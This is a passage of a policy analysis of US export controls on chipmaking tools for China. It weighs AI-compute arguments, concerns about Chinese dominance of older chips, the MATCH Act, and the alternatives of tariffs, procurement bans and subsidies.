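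Nikakhtar's economic argument is stronger. She said China was running more capacity for older chips than the market needed, to drive everyone else out, and that every foundry in the world was losing market share as a result. She said foundries such as TSMC pay for their 3 nm and 5 nm chips with what they earn on older ones. If Chinese fabs took that business, Western and Taiwanese companies would have less money to stay ahead in advanced chips. She probably overstates how much of the money comes from older chips, since advanced ones earn a great deal too. But her argument is plausible, because a fab that has written off its machines can profit from older chips for many years.

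Officials had used a similar argument about research money to defend sales to China. Both arguments can be right because they concern different companies. An American toolmaker earns money when a Chinese fab expands, while a foundry elsewhere that makes the same chips loses orders to that fab.

Nikakhtar's remedy fits the problem less well. Requiring licences for older chips sold to China would not slow Chinese fabs, and might help them by removing foreign competitors from their home market. Only limits on chipmaking tools would reduce the capacity she complained about. She also wanted those limits, and singled out the DUV machines made by the Dutch company ASML. She said China had bought them almost freely before the Netherlands began to require licences in 2023, and had used them to make 7 nm chips with the help of engineers hired from the Netherlands and Taiwan.

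The Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, made a related argument a month earlier in its report *Foundational Fabs*, warning that the restrictions on advanced tools could push China to dominate older chips instead. A government that has set aside money for chipmaking but cannot buy the best machines will buy the next best. Import figures are consistent with this argument. China's spending on foreign chipmaking tools grew in 2023, and lithography machines contributed most to the growth, according to *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*.

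A government that accepted Silverado's warning could restrict more tools, but it could also put tariffs on Chinese chips or subsidise its own fabs. The import figures are ambiguous too, because a Chinese company that buys a lithography machine ostensibly for older chips may intend to use it for something else.

### One machine for both kinds of chip

People who care mainly about AI worry that the same machines can make both older and advanced chips. Immersion DUV machines, for example, can make 28 nm chips, which the United States leaves alone, and 7 nm chips, which it restricts. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave this example at a House hearing on export controls. ASML makes almost all of these machines. Ball said the Dutch government requires licences for many models but lets certain Chinese companies buy others, such as the NXT:1980i, to make older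 chips.

A rule that depends on the customer works only if officials know who the customer is and what it will do with the machine. In 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that some advanced DUV machines were off limits only to particular Chinese companies, so any other company in China could buy them. The committee's *Selling the Forges of the Future* also describes substitute companies that could still buy American tools that restricted Chinese companies could not. By contrast, no Chinese company may buy EUV machines. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called the EUV ban remarkably successful and the sale of immersion machines a loophole.

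In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) predicted that China's several hundred DUV machines would almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in 2026, which Huawei would then package into AI processors. They proposed judging tools by their technical performance, presuming denial of export licenses for all of China instead of for listed companies, and restricting the servicing of machines already there. Presuming denial for the whole country would remove the need to guess which customers make advanced chips, but it would also stop sales to fabs that make only older ones.

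### Brown's model of Chinese AI chip output

Nick Brown's 2026 paper *DUV Immersion Lithography: The Foundation of US AI Compute Advantage* is the most detailed attempt to work out what a cutoff would achieve. Brown co-founded the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new think tank, and explained the argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology.

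Brown first considers how much control the United States keeps over the processors China uses. If a Chinese company rents processors in a foreign data centre, Washington can cut off its access at any time. If the company buys American processors, Washington has influence only until they ship. It has very little influence over processors that China makes for itself. Aqib Zakaria, one of the interviewers, estimated that in October 2026 China had about one million Chinese-designed AI processors, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, and could access almost another million in data centres in South-East Asia. He put the US total at more than 30 million. Zakaria said these numbers were uncertain, but the gap is so wide that the United States would still be ahead even if they contained large errors.

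To close the gap by making its own processors, China needs lithography machines. Brown estimates that it imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, close to two-thirds of ASML's immersion exports. He prices them at $60 million to $80 million each, so 180 machines would cost $10.8 billion to $14.4 billion, consistent with his total of over $10 billion. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, puts the total stock at 343 machines, including 270 from ASML that can make 7 nm processors. If these figures are right, China bought about half of its stock in two years.

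Brown then uses the model to estimate how many AI chips the machines could produce if lithography were the only limit. He assumes that China will learn to make its own etching and deposition tools, which US controls also restrict. He thinks this is likely in time, because these tools are far easier to copy than lithography machines. He also assumes that until some way into the 2030s, China will not make immersion machines good enough for AI chips in numbers that would significantly expand its output.

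In the scenario without further imports, China moves all its machines to its most advanced fabs and makes only AI chips there, but still produces only about a tenth as many as the United States through 2035. (The US figure presumably includes chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for American companies.) China would be very unlikely to reach even a tenth, since it would have to stop using those machines to make phone processors and 28 nm chips.

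In the other scenario, China keeps importing at its 2024 and 2025 rate. Brown says it could then come close to the United States in about ten years, or possibly draw level, if US production tapers off while China's accelerates and Beijing prioritizes AI, though he does not predict this. He prefers to ask how large the American advantage will be, and objects to treating the matter as a race that one side wins by making one more chip than the other.

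The import scenario depends heavily on the United States slowing down. Ninety more machines a year for ten years would add 900 to the present 343, making 1,243, 3.6 times as many. If today's stock could supply at most a tenth of US output, the larger stock could supply roughly 36%, or 43% if only the 270 machines known to be capable of 7 nm count today and all the new ones are capable of it. The rest of the gap would close only if US output fell well short of expectations or Chinese fabs got many more chips out of each machine. Continued imports probably would not bring parity by themselves, but they could shrink an American lead of ten to one to between two and three to one, which is a large change for anyone who thinks computing power decides who leads in AI.

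The assumption about Chinese lithography machines is the most likely to be wrong. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* describes a state-backed project in Shanghai, coordinated with Huawei, that has moved from prototypes into early production and plans to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Twenty machines is less than a quarter of what China has been importing each year, and Chinese fabs don't yet know how well the new machines work. But if output doubled every year after that, China would build 80 machines in 2029 and 160 in 2030. Brown's timetable would then be too slow, and a cutoff would have delayed China by only a few years.

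Brown thinks even a limited delay is worth having. He wants the United States to keep its advantage into the 2030s to give it more time to deal with the consequences of increasingly powerful AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can). He also expects Beijing to react less sharply to a gradual, long-term restriction than to a sudden one, and so to be less likely to cut off exports of rare earths, metals that many Western factories depend on.

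### What the MATCH Act would do

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would turn much of this argument into law. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced a Senate bill on 13 April. The Senate bill (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026) is stricter than the revised version Baumgartner offered in committee later that month (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

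| Subject | Senate bill | Revised House version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Names all immersion DUV machines and several other kinds of tool | Refers to technical entries in the US control list |
| Companies that lose access at all their fabs | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei and Chinese toolmakers | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if US controls already restricted them on 1 January 2026, and Chinese toolmakers |
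| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The Senate bill would require anyone selling immersion DUV machines to any Chinese-owned fab in China to get a licence, and officials would have a policy of refusing it. The same rule would cover certain etching tools, tools that deposit cobalt and tools that make vertical connections through a chip. As in the House version, fabs in China that foreign companies already own and run would be exempt.

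The Senate bill would also cover any other tool that China and the other "countries of concern" cannot make well enough or in large enough numbers. They make enough if they can meet 75% of their own demand, and the quality is good enough if makers of advanced chips elsewhere would be at least as willing to use the Chinese tool as the market leader's. The test applies regardless of which chips the tool makes, so officials could find that it covers a machine for 180 nm chips if no Chinese company makes a comparable one. Under the revised House version, officials would apply a similar test, but only after identifying tools that warrant controls on national security grounds. On paper, the bill goes well beyond what a concern about AI would require and comes closer to what Nikakhtar wanted.

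The Senate bill names five Chinese chip companies: the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Huawei. It identifies SMIC, CXMT and YMTC partly by citing the existing law that stops federal agencies from buying their chips. All five would lose access to American and allied goods at every fab they own or operate, including fabs that make only older chips. The restriction would cover machines, parts and materials, including foreign goods with any American content. It would also apply to the companies' subsidiaries and joint-venture partners.

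The revised House version does not name Hua Hong or Huawei, so Hua Hong's plants that make older chips could keep buying many ordinary supplies, but not the machines the bill bans for the whole country. The condition about existing controls may also matter for CXMT, which BIS left off the Entity List in 2024.

The House and Senate versions both define servicing broadly, to include repairs, calibration, remote software updates, training and maintenance advice. The Senate bill sets a policy of refusing licences for this work at the fabs it covers, and for work on the banned machines at other Chinese-owned fabs. The House version requires a licence, but its main clause on servicing does not set that policy, so officials have more room to let ordinary repairs continue.

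Officials would first try to persuade the countries that make the tools, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt equivalent controls. The Senate bill allows 150 days for this. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they had tried to prevent stockpiling and an ally was taking concrete steps. China could use the time to buy more machines. At Brown's rate of 90 a year, it would import about 37 in 150 days, 59 in 240 days and 74 in 300 days, the most the House version allows.

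If an ally does not adopt the controls, the Senate bill requires officials to certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. The Commerce Department must then impose the controls itself. It can claim jurisdiction over the foreign machines directly or bar suppliers from providing essential components for them. The revised House version lists deep-ultraviolet light sources, lasers and optics among the parts that officials should consider. Once an ally has adopted equivalent controls, the department can lift the American ones, but it must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its own.

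The threat would give the Netherlands and Japan a reason to agree, since they would otherwise lose control of their own export licences. The revised House version adds that nothing in it directs officials to impose unilateral controls if allied rules would not have the same practical effect. Its drafters evidently did not want American companies to lose sales to foreign competitors.

### Backers, opponents and the defence bill

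The bill has support in both parties. Baumgartner's first co-sponsors included John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, and several Democrats (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. It has 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In the Senate, Ricketts introduced it with the Republican Jim Risch and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer.

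Congressman Michael Baumgartner presents his bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment as a way to close gaps in the existing rules (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). The advocacy group FDD Action makes the same case and stresses the gap between American and allied rules (*H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware*, 2026). The bill also has a commercial motive. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as its main targets, and notes the complaint that their sales to China put American toolmakers at a disadvantage.

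Moolenaar has also applied the argument about dominance to the toolmakers. He told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and will "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market". IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) summarises the newspaper's reporting. The Dutch government was not persuaded and wants the bill dropped.

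Estimates usually put ASML's servicing revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but IO+ says the bill could endanger up to $9 billion of the company's sales in all. That is plausible as a yearly figure, because 90 machines at Brown's prices would bring in $5.4 billion to $7.2 billion before any servicing. China has also adopted decrees this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. As a result, ASML might be unable to obey American law without breaking Chinese law.

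Opponents say a servicing ban could also fail to achieve its aim, because Chinese engineers could take apart and copy the machines that ASML no longer serviced. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous critic of the MATCH Act, complains that officials and the press have hardly discussed what would happen to the estimated 350 machines after ASML left. According to the same article, by 23 November 2026 the act was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which would ban all sales of immersion machines to China and cut off servicing. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so the act has a better chance than it would alone, but the two chambers must still agree on a final text.

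### The fear of shortages

Neither the Senate bill nor the revised House version mentions the risk of a chip shortage or requires officials to study how the controls would affect carmakers or medical device makers. Both do call for regular reports on tools, fabs and diplomacy. Supporters can still find some answers to these concerns in the bill and in the arguments for it.

In Brown's scenario without imports, China still has the 343 machines it owns, and foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt. The servicing ban is harder to defend on these grounds because the Senate bill would apply it to all of SMIC's and Hua Hong's fabs, including those that make only older chips. The House version carries less of this risk.

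People concerned about AI can also point out that most of the chips scarce in 2021 do not need immersion machines. The shortages the Commerce Department listed were mainly at 65 nm and above, where fabs can print with simpler DUV machines. A bill that restricted only immersion lithography would mostly spare those chips. The MATCH Act might go further, because its test for other tools does not depend on what the tools make.

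Supporters and opponents of a ban both risk counting the same machine twice, as a loss to Chinese AI and as a loss to the supply of older chips. Blocking the sale of a new immersion machine does little to slow Chinese AI if the Chinese fab would have used it for 28 nm car chips, and it does not reduce the supply of car chips if the fab would have used it for AI processors. Brown's ceiling assumes that every machine goes to AI, while a forecast of severe shortages has to assume that most go to older chips, so the ban cannot have both effects in full.

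People who share Nikakhtar's fear can't use that answer, because they want China to make fewer older chips. They have to argue that dependence on China is the greater danger, because a country that dominates a market can create a shortage whenever it likes. They also have to argue that other countries would build the missing capacity if they no longer had to compete with subsidised Chinese fabs. Investors might well find such plants more attractive then, but new plants take years to reach full output, as with the Vanguard and NXP fab in Singapore.

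## The case against using export controls on older chips

Someone can share Nikakhtar's fear of Chinese dominance and still think export controls are the wrong remedy. The danger is that factories outside China will come to rely on Chinese chips. Whether that happens depends on what those factories buy and whether anyone else finds it worthwhile to make the same parts. Governments can influence both with tariffs, purchasing rules and subsidies, without restricting what Chinese fabs import. Some critics go further and oppose export controls of any breadth, because they think Chinese companies respond by learning to do without foreign suppliers.

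### Rhodium Group's comparison of the options

In May 2024 Rhodium Group compared the measures the United States could use against Chinese-made older chips.

| Measure | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs on national security or unfair-trade grounds | The president or trade officials can impose them after an investigation of up to a year | They miss chips inside other goods unless officials extend them to components |
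| Anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties | Officials must show that Chinese pricing or subsidies harm US industry, or threaten to | Cases take 12 to 18 months, and evidence of dumping is thin |
| Cybersecurity rules | Officials bar Chinese chips from sensitive networks and equipment | They need a security reason, though they can act quickly |
| Export controls on tools | BIS limits what Chinese fabs can buy | Allies are reluctant, and many tools make both older and advanced chips |
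| Blocking sanctions | The Treasury bans all dealings with a company | They could badly disrupt electronics supply |
| Purchasing bans | Federal agencies stop buying goods with Chinese chips | The existing ban starts only in December 2027 |
| Subsidies | The government helps pay for fabs elsewhere | The sums are small for the task |

Rhodium Group called export controls a "messier option". BIS was already struggling to separate tools for advanced chips from tools for older ones, and Rhodium Group expected wider rules to leak even more.

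It was also difficult to get allies to join. The Dutch and German governments were already objecting to further controls, arguing that these would speed up China's replacement of foreign suppliers and cost their own companies revenue they needed to stay competitive. European companies were also tying themselves more closely to China. In 2023 the chipmaker STMicroelectronics announced a joint venture with China's Sanan Optoelectronics to make power devices, and Volkswagen announced one with a Chinese designer of chips for self-driving cars. Rhodium Group thought such ties made Germany less likely to support measures that would unwind them.

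The Dutch response to the MATCH Act supports this so far. In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied against the bill in Washington. He said that keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands "must happen on a voluntary basis", according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that his government formally rejected the bill in November and called its reach beyond US borders "unacceptable". The government prefers to judge licences case by case. But the Netherlands did adopt controls on some DUV machines in 2023 under American pressure, so its refusal may not be final.

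None of the alternatives to export controls would do much about AI. A tariff on Chinese car chips, for example, does not stop a Chinese fab from using immersion lithography machines to make AI processors. Rhodium Group's comparison is therefore a good response to Nikakhtar's argument but hardly addresses Brown's.

### A tariff that misses most of the chips

The United States has imposed a tariff on Chinese semiconductors since August 2018, initially at 25%. President Biden doubled the rate to 50%, effective 1 January 2025. The tariff covers 18 customs categories, from purified silicon and simple diodes to processors and memory chips.

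An importer pays the tariff on a Chinese chip only when the chip is imported on its own. Kilcrease and Gertz (2026), in *Public Comments Submitted in Response to USTR Initiation of Section 301 Investigations*, call these tariffs "largely without impact" because the United States imports few chips directly from China. Most Chinese chips arrive inside another product. Others come through a third country, often in South-East Asia, where a company does the final packaging.

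Suppose a Chinese power chip costs $1. An American company that imports the loose chip from China pays a 50-cent tariff. If a factory in Malaysia first solders the chip onto a $200 control unit, the company that imports the unit pays no chip tariff.

Kilcrease and Gertz propose a component tariff, which would charge the importer for the chip inside the unit, either as a share of the chip's value or as a fixed sum per chip. At 50%, the tariff on a $1 chip would add 50 cents to the $200 unit, or 0.25%. If a similar chip from elsewhere cost $1.30, the Chinese chip would be 20 cents more expensive after the tariff. That difference wouldn't justify redesigning a product for one unit, but a manufacturer buying a million chips could save $200,000 by switching.

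How easily the manufacturer can switch depends on the chip. Microcontrollers run proprietary software and come in many different packages, so replacing one takes considerable work. Rhodium Group says analog and power chips are substantially easier to swap, at least in theory. Chinese price cuts also pose the greatest danger to rival producers of these chips, so a component tariff would have the most effect where the concern about dominance is greatest. To collect it, however, customs officers would need to know the origin of every chip in a product, and many importers would have trouble telling them. BIS has had to survey American companies to learn how many Chinese chips their products contain.

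### An added tariff of zero

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) had a chance to close this gap in 2025. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets USTR respond to unfair foreign practices that burden American commerce. In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, it opened a Section 301 investigation into older chips made in China, including those inside cars, medical devices and other goods.

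A year later, USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) reported its finding that China was trying to dominate the chip industry through state control and heavy subsidies, and that this made American companies dangerously dependent. USTR responded with an additional tariff, set at 0% until 23 June 2027. USTR must announce the new rate at least 30 days before then, and importers will pay it on top of the existing 50% tariff.

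The added tariff covers the same 18 categories as the old one and, as the tariff schedule stands, will not apply to finished goods that contain chips. Such goods are the main route by which Chinese chips reach the United States, and USTR's investigation covered them. A separate 25% tariff on certain semiconductors, which President Trump imposed in January 2026 on national security grounds, did not cover finished goods either.

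A legal analysis on Mondaq attributes the zero tariff rate to the trade truce the United States and China reached the month before. A higher rate might have upset the truce, and leaving the 2027 rate open gave Trump something to bargain with. If that is right, fear of Chinese retaliation limits tariffs as well as export controls.

### The excess-capacity findings of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 USTR announced much broader findings. It had investigated "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing, which roughly means that governments keep more factories running than a market would support, and found against 14 economies. It named more than 20 Chinese industries, including semiconductors.

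When USTR opened the investigation in March, it defined excess capacity as underused capacity that governments sustain. Chinese makers of older chips might have escaped that definition, since Kilcrease and Gertz noted that the major ones were using a normal share of their capacity for the industry. But the November findings cover any capacity or production persistently above what would exist under market conditions, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Even a fab running at full capacity can therefore count as excess if it would never have opened without state money.

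The proposed remedy is a tariff on nearly all goods from each economy, whatever chips they contain. Most Chinese goods would face a combined rate of up to 20%, including a 12.5% tariff over forced labour that already applies to many of them. For those goods, the increase would be 7.5 percentage points (Wiley Rein, *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs*, 2026). Some products would face a rate of up to 10%, and others, including certain household appliances and toys, would be exempt. If talks with Beijing fail, USTR may instead charge up to 40% on all Chinese goods.

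This does little to close the gap. A router from China would face the same 20% tariff whether its chips came from Shanghai or Texas, and a router from Malaysia would face up to 18% either way. The manufacturer might lower the tariff by moving assembly, but not by changing the chips. Bare Chinese chips on neither list of exceptions would face up to 20% on top of the existing 50%, with any current forced-labour tariff counted towards the 20%. But few importers bring in bare Chinese chips.

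The rates are also only proposals. According to Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026), comments are due on 5 January 2027, hearings begin on 25 January, and USTR has not announced when the rates would take effect.

### What federal agencies may buy

Congress took another approach in Section 5949 of the defence law for 2023, which bans certain federal purchases. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, or from other companies that the commerce or defence secretary links to the government of a country of concern. Unlike the tariffs, the ban applies to chips inside other products. The MATCH Act cites Section 5949 when it identifies the three named companies.

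For critical systems, the ban also covers products that use other products containing such chips. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), the proposed rule that would implement the ban, gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone. An agency could not buy the station for a critical system if the drone contained a banned chip, even if the station had none.

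Before making an offer, the seller must make reasonable inquiries about the chips in its products, asking its suppliers if necessary, and certify the result. If it finds a banned chip after winning the contract, it must report this within 72 hours, although the law would have allowed up to 60 days. To encourage honesty, the law protects suppliers that report in time from civil liability. If they made the product themselves, they must also try to remove the chip.

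The ban covers even the smallest purchases, but it has generous exceptions. Agencies may keep equipment they already own and buy spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until 23 December 2028. These exceptions should limit sudden shortages, though they delay the effect on Chinese chipmakers.

Direct government purchases make up only about 1% of the chip market, according to an estimate that Kilcrease and Gertz cite, though counting chips inside other goods would raise the share. The checks may affect more of the market than the ban does. The FAR Council expects most companies to review all the electronics they might offer the government. A company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may prefer to keep Chinese chips out of every unit, or it may decide that selling to the government is not worth the trouble. Kilcrease and Gertz warn that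 strict purchasing rules can leave agencies with worse goods or even no qualified supplier, but they think the system for tracing chips could be a model for collecting tariffs on components.

### Subsidies and a club of buyers

Tariffs and bans can discourage purchases from China, but other manufacturers still have to make the chips. The CHIPS Act was meant to help, and by May 2024 the Commerce Department had awarded more than $1.7 billion to companies that promised to make older chips. Rhodium Group called even the full allocation for older chips, up to $10 billion, "a drop in the bucket". It estimated Chinese state support for chipmaking at more than $150 billion over a decade, although that figure includes advanced chips.

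The low price of older chips also weakens the effect of a subsidy. A wafer of the newest chips can sell for $20,000 to $50,000, and a wafer of older chips for a few hundred dollars. A subsidy lowers the cost of building a fab, but the fab then has to compete with Chinese ones on price. Rhodium Group reported that in late 2023 SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip were winning customers from foreign foundries with lower prices, and that competitors responded by cutting theirs by 10% to 30%. An investor who expects this price competition to continue may turn down even a well-subsidised project.

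For this reason Kilcrease and Gertz want governments to guarantee demand. They propose a "chips club" of the United States, Europe, Japan and other partners. Members would keep Chinese older chips out of government purchases and sensitive infrastructure, charge a common tariff on them (including those inside other goods), and charge no tariffs on each other's chips. The club would aim to keep other producers in business while still leaving Chinese chips part of the market. The United States could hardly do this alone, because it accounts for only about 25% of final chip consumption and about 8% of the world's capacity for making older chips. That share of capacity should rise to 10% by 2032.

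Kilcrease and Gertz do not argue against export controls on tools. But a club might appeal more to the allies, because tool controls take sales away from ASML, while a tariff on Chinese chips would protect European chipmakers such as Infineon. European carmakers would probably object, since they want cheap chips to compete with Chinese electric cars. The November findings may not help the club's chances, since USTR also accused Japan, South Korea and Taiwan of excess capacity in semiconductors, and the club would need all three.

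The United States has not even taken the simpler step of extending its limits on investment in China from advanced chips to older ones, so American investors may still help pay for the Chinese capacity that worries Washington.

Tariffs, purchasing bans and subsidies deal more directly with dependence on Chinese chips than export controls do. But so far the main tariff misses its target, the additional tariff is set at zero, the purchasing ban doesn't take effect for another year, and the subsidies are modest. Nobody yet knows whether this approach would work, because no government has seriously tried it.

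### Do controls help Chinese toolmakers?

Paul Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls already go too far. A fab has little reason to try an unproven Chinese machine while it can buy a reliable foreign one, since a faulty machine can ruin many wafers. When BIS cuts off the foreign machine, the fab has to work with a Chinese supplier, which can then test and improve its product in real production. Triolo says this makes every restricted fab an incubator for Chinese toolmakers. He thinks memory chips were an especially bad choice for controls. They are easier to make than logic chips and do not need the most advanced lithography, so Chinese toolmakers can learn on them and then apply the lessons to logic.

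This argument should be even stronger for older chips. The tools used to make them are easier to copy, as Miller's point about the number of suppliers suggests, so a ban would reserve a market for Chinese toolmakers that they could serve fairly soon.

Triolo's proposals go well beyond leaving older chips alone. He says nobody in the industry considered 16/14 nm advanced even in 2022, and suggests moving the limit to 3 or 2 nm and lifting all controls on memory. That would allow China to buy tools for 5 nm chips, the generation that includes Nvidia's H200. One can accept his account of how Chinese toolmakers learn and still think these changes would loosen the controls too much.

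ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the same prediction about his company's machines in October 2026. He said the MATCH Act would push Beijing to develop its own tools faster, and that limits on immersion machines "might slow down China" but would not stop it, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Bits&Chips' *ASML CEO sets heart on more assertive EU* reports that chief executive Christophe Fouquet questioned the motive for the controls in October 2024, saying they had become less about national security and more about economics.

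Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, presents the Chinese government's position in *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026). It uses Fouquet's remarks to argue that the controls hurt Western companies and speed up China's self-reliance.

All of them have an interest in looser controls. Triolo is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that advises international companies. ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and Fouquet has said that much of its business there is in older chips. China's government wants to buy the machines, and if its leaders believed that a ban would help their industry more than harm it, they would have less reason to complain about one. They may, however, want to buy foreign machines now while developing their own.

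ASML's prediction could still be right despite the company's interest. ASML knows the machines better than anyone, and it would be among the first to suffer if China learned to build them. Dassen also conceded that a ban might slow China down, which is all Brown hopes for.

### Lost research money

Critics also argue that the controls undermine Sullivan's own goal of the largest possible lead. Chipmaking tools are one of the few parts of the industry in which American companies still do advanced manufacturing. Triolo argues that losing Chinese customers will leave American toolmakers with less to spend on research just as their Chinese competitors improve. He cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls impose significant costs on the domestic companies that produce the protected technology.

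Dassen warned that a full ban on servicing in China could cut ASML's revenue by 14% to 15% and its operating income by 16% to 17%. ASML expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, so it would lose €6.2 billion to €6.8 billion a year in revenue. That is several times the usual estimate of its servicing revenue in China, so Dassen's figure probably includes lost sales of machines.

ASML could lose its Chinese revenue at present and still pay for its research. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned a net profit of €4.96 billion on sales of €11.66 billion, and customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. The argument is stronger for companies that earn less or depend more on Chinese customers, and it would be stronger for ASML too if demand from AI companies fell.

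### Retaliation

China can answer controls on tools by withholding materials. In August 2023, it began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. Rhodium Group found that by the following spring, exports had recovered for most countries but remained at zero for the United States and the Netherlands and low for Japan. Those three countries led the controls on chipmaking tools, so Beijing seems to have singled them out for punishment.

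In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Triolo blames American technology controls for this, and says the resulting dependence will limit what the United States can do to China for a decade. He notes that all American missile guidance systems contain such magnets. But Beijing acted two days after Trump announced steep tariffs on imports from almost every country, so they were a more immediate cause. Triolo's argument better fits the wider restrictions China announced that October, ten days after BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed firms. Both governments later suspended these measures.

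The danger of retaliation is a good argument against sudden controls of any kind, but it gives little reason to choose tariffs instead. IO+ reports that Beijing is expected to further limit exports of critical raw materials if the MATCH Act passes. Americans who favour controls can reply that China's willingness to retaliate this way is why they don't want to depend on it for older chips as well as raw materials.

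### Beijing's older ambitions

Supporters of controls also reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before 2022. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. A year later it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with a target of meeting 70% of the country's chip needs domestically within a decade. USTR counted more than 100 central and local plans for the industry over the past 25 years. China's last published market share targets were 80% of sales at home and 56% abroad. SIA (2025), the trade association of American chipmakers, lists state investment, cheap loans, tax breaks and discounted land among the support that came with the plans.

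Chinese chip companies were already gaining share in their home market before the October 2022 rule. According to Chinese research firms that Rhodium Group cites, their share rose from about 6% in 2015 to 23% in 2021 for power chips, and from about 6% in 2016 to 14% in 2022 for analog chips. The new controls cannot have caused that growth, though the 2019 US restrictions on Huawei may have contributed.

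But Triolo's argument is about how the controls changed what companies do, and Beijing's older plans do not refute it. Despite nearly a decade of plans and subsidies, Chinese companies met only about 12% of the country's demand for chips in 2023, far below the 70% target. Officials had long wanted Chinese fabs and electronics makers to buy Chinese products, but many had preferred foreign ones. The controls gave these companies their own reason to switch, because a foreign supplier might suddenly have to stop deliveries.

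A better reply is that a ban can be worth having even if it leads China to make its own machines sooner. Suppose China would make enough immersion machines of its own by 2036 if it could keep buying ASML's, and by 2032 if a ban began at the end of 2026. The ban would make China self-sufficient four years earlier, but it would also leave China short of machines for the six years before that.

Whether this is a good trade depends on which threat is the concern. Someone who expects the next few years to be decisive for AI would gladly take the six years. The trade offers less to someone worried about Chinese dominance of older chips, because China could resume its expansion in 2032 with machines that no foreign government could withhold, and Chinese toolmakers would have had four more years to win customers abroad.

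## Did the shortage shape the policy?

US officials were already treating advanced and older chips differently when the shortage began, and they continued to after it ended. The shortage therefore cannot be the original reason for sparing older chips, but it may have strengthened the case for doing so. There is also some evidence that it influenced how officials designed the October 2022 rule.

### The SMIC listing of December 2020

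On 18 December 2020, a month before President Trump's first term ended, BIS put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List. It set a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, including EUV machines, and case-by-case review for everything else.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cites China's policy of military-civil fusion and evidence of SMIC's dealings with the Chinese military industry as reasons for listing SMIC. It does not mention a shortage. On a call with reporters, a Commerce Department official said SMIC was "primarily producing at higher, older legacy technology nodes" and would need an American tool to reach 10 nm. The official called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's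 SMIC* (2020).

BIS treated SMIC more leniently than most of the 77 names it listed that day, 60 of which faced a presumption of denial for everything. But another official on the same call said the department had "hard evidence" that SMIC's customers were using its chips to support the Chinese military. SMIC made mostly older chips, so the chips used this way probably included older ones. BIS was thus willing to tolerate some military use of older chips before most manufacturers had run short of them. According to Verdict, the shortage began to seriously harm industry in early 2021.

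### Did the listing make the shortage worse?

The listing could have worsened the shortage by limiting SMIC's output, or by frightening customers into hoarding chips or ordering them elsewhere.

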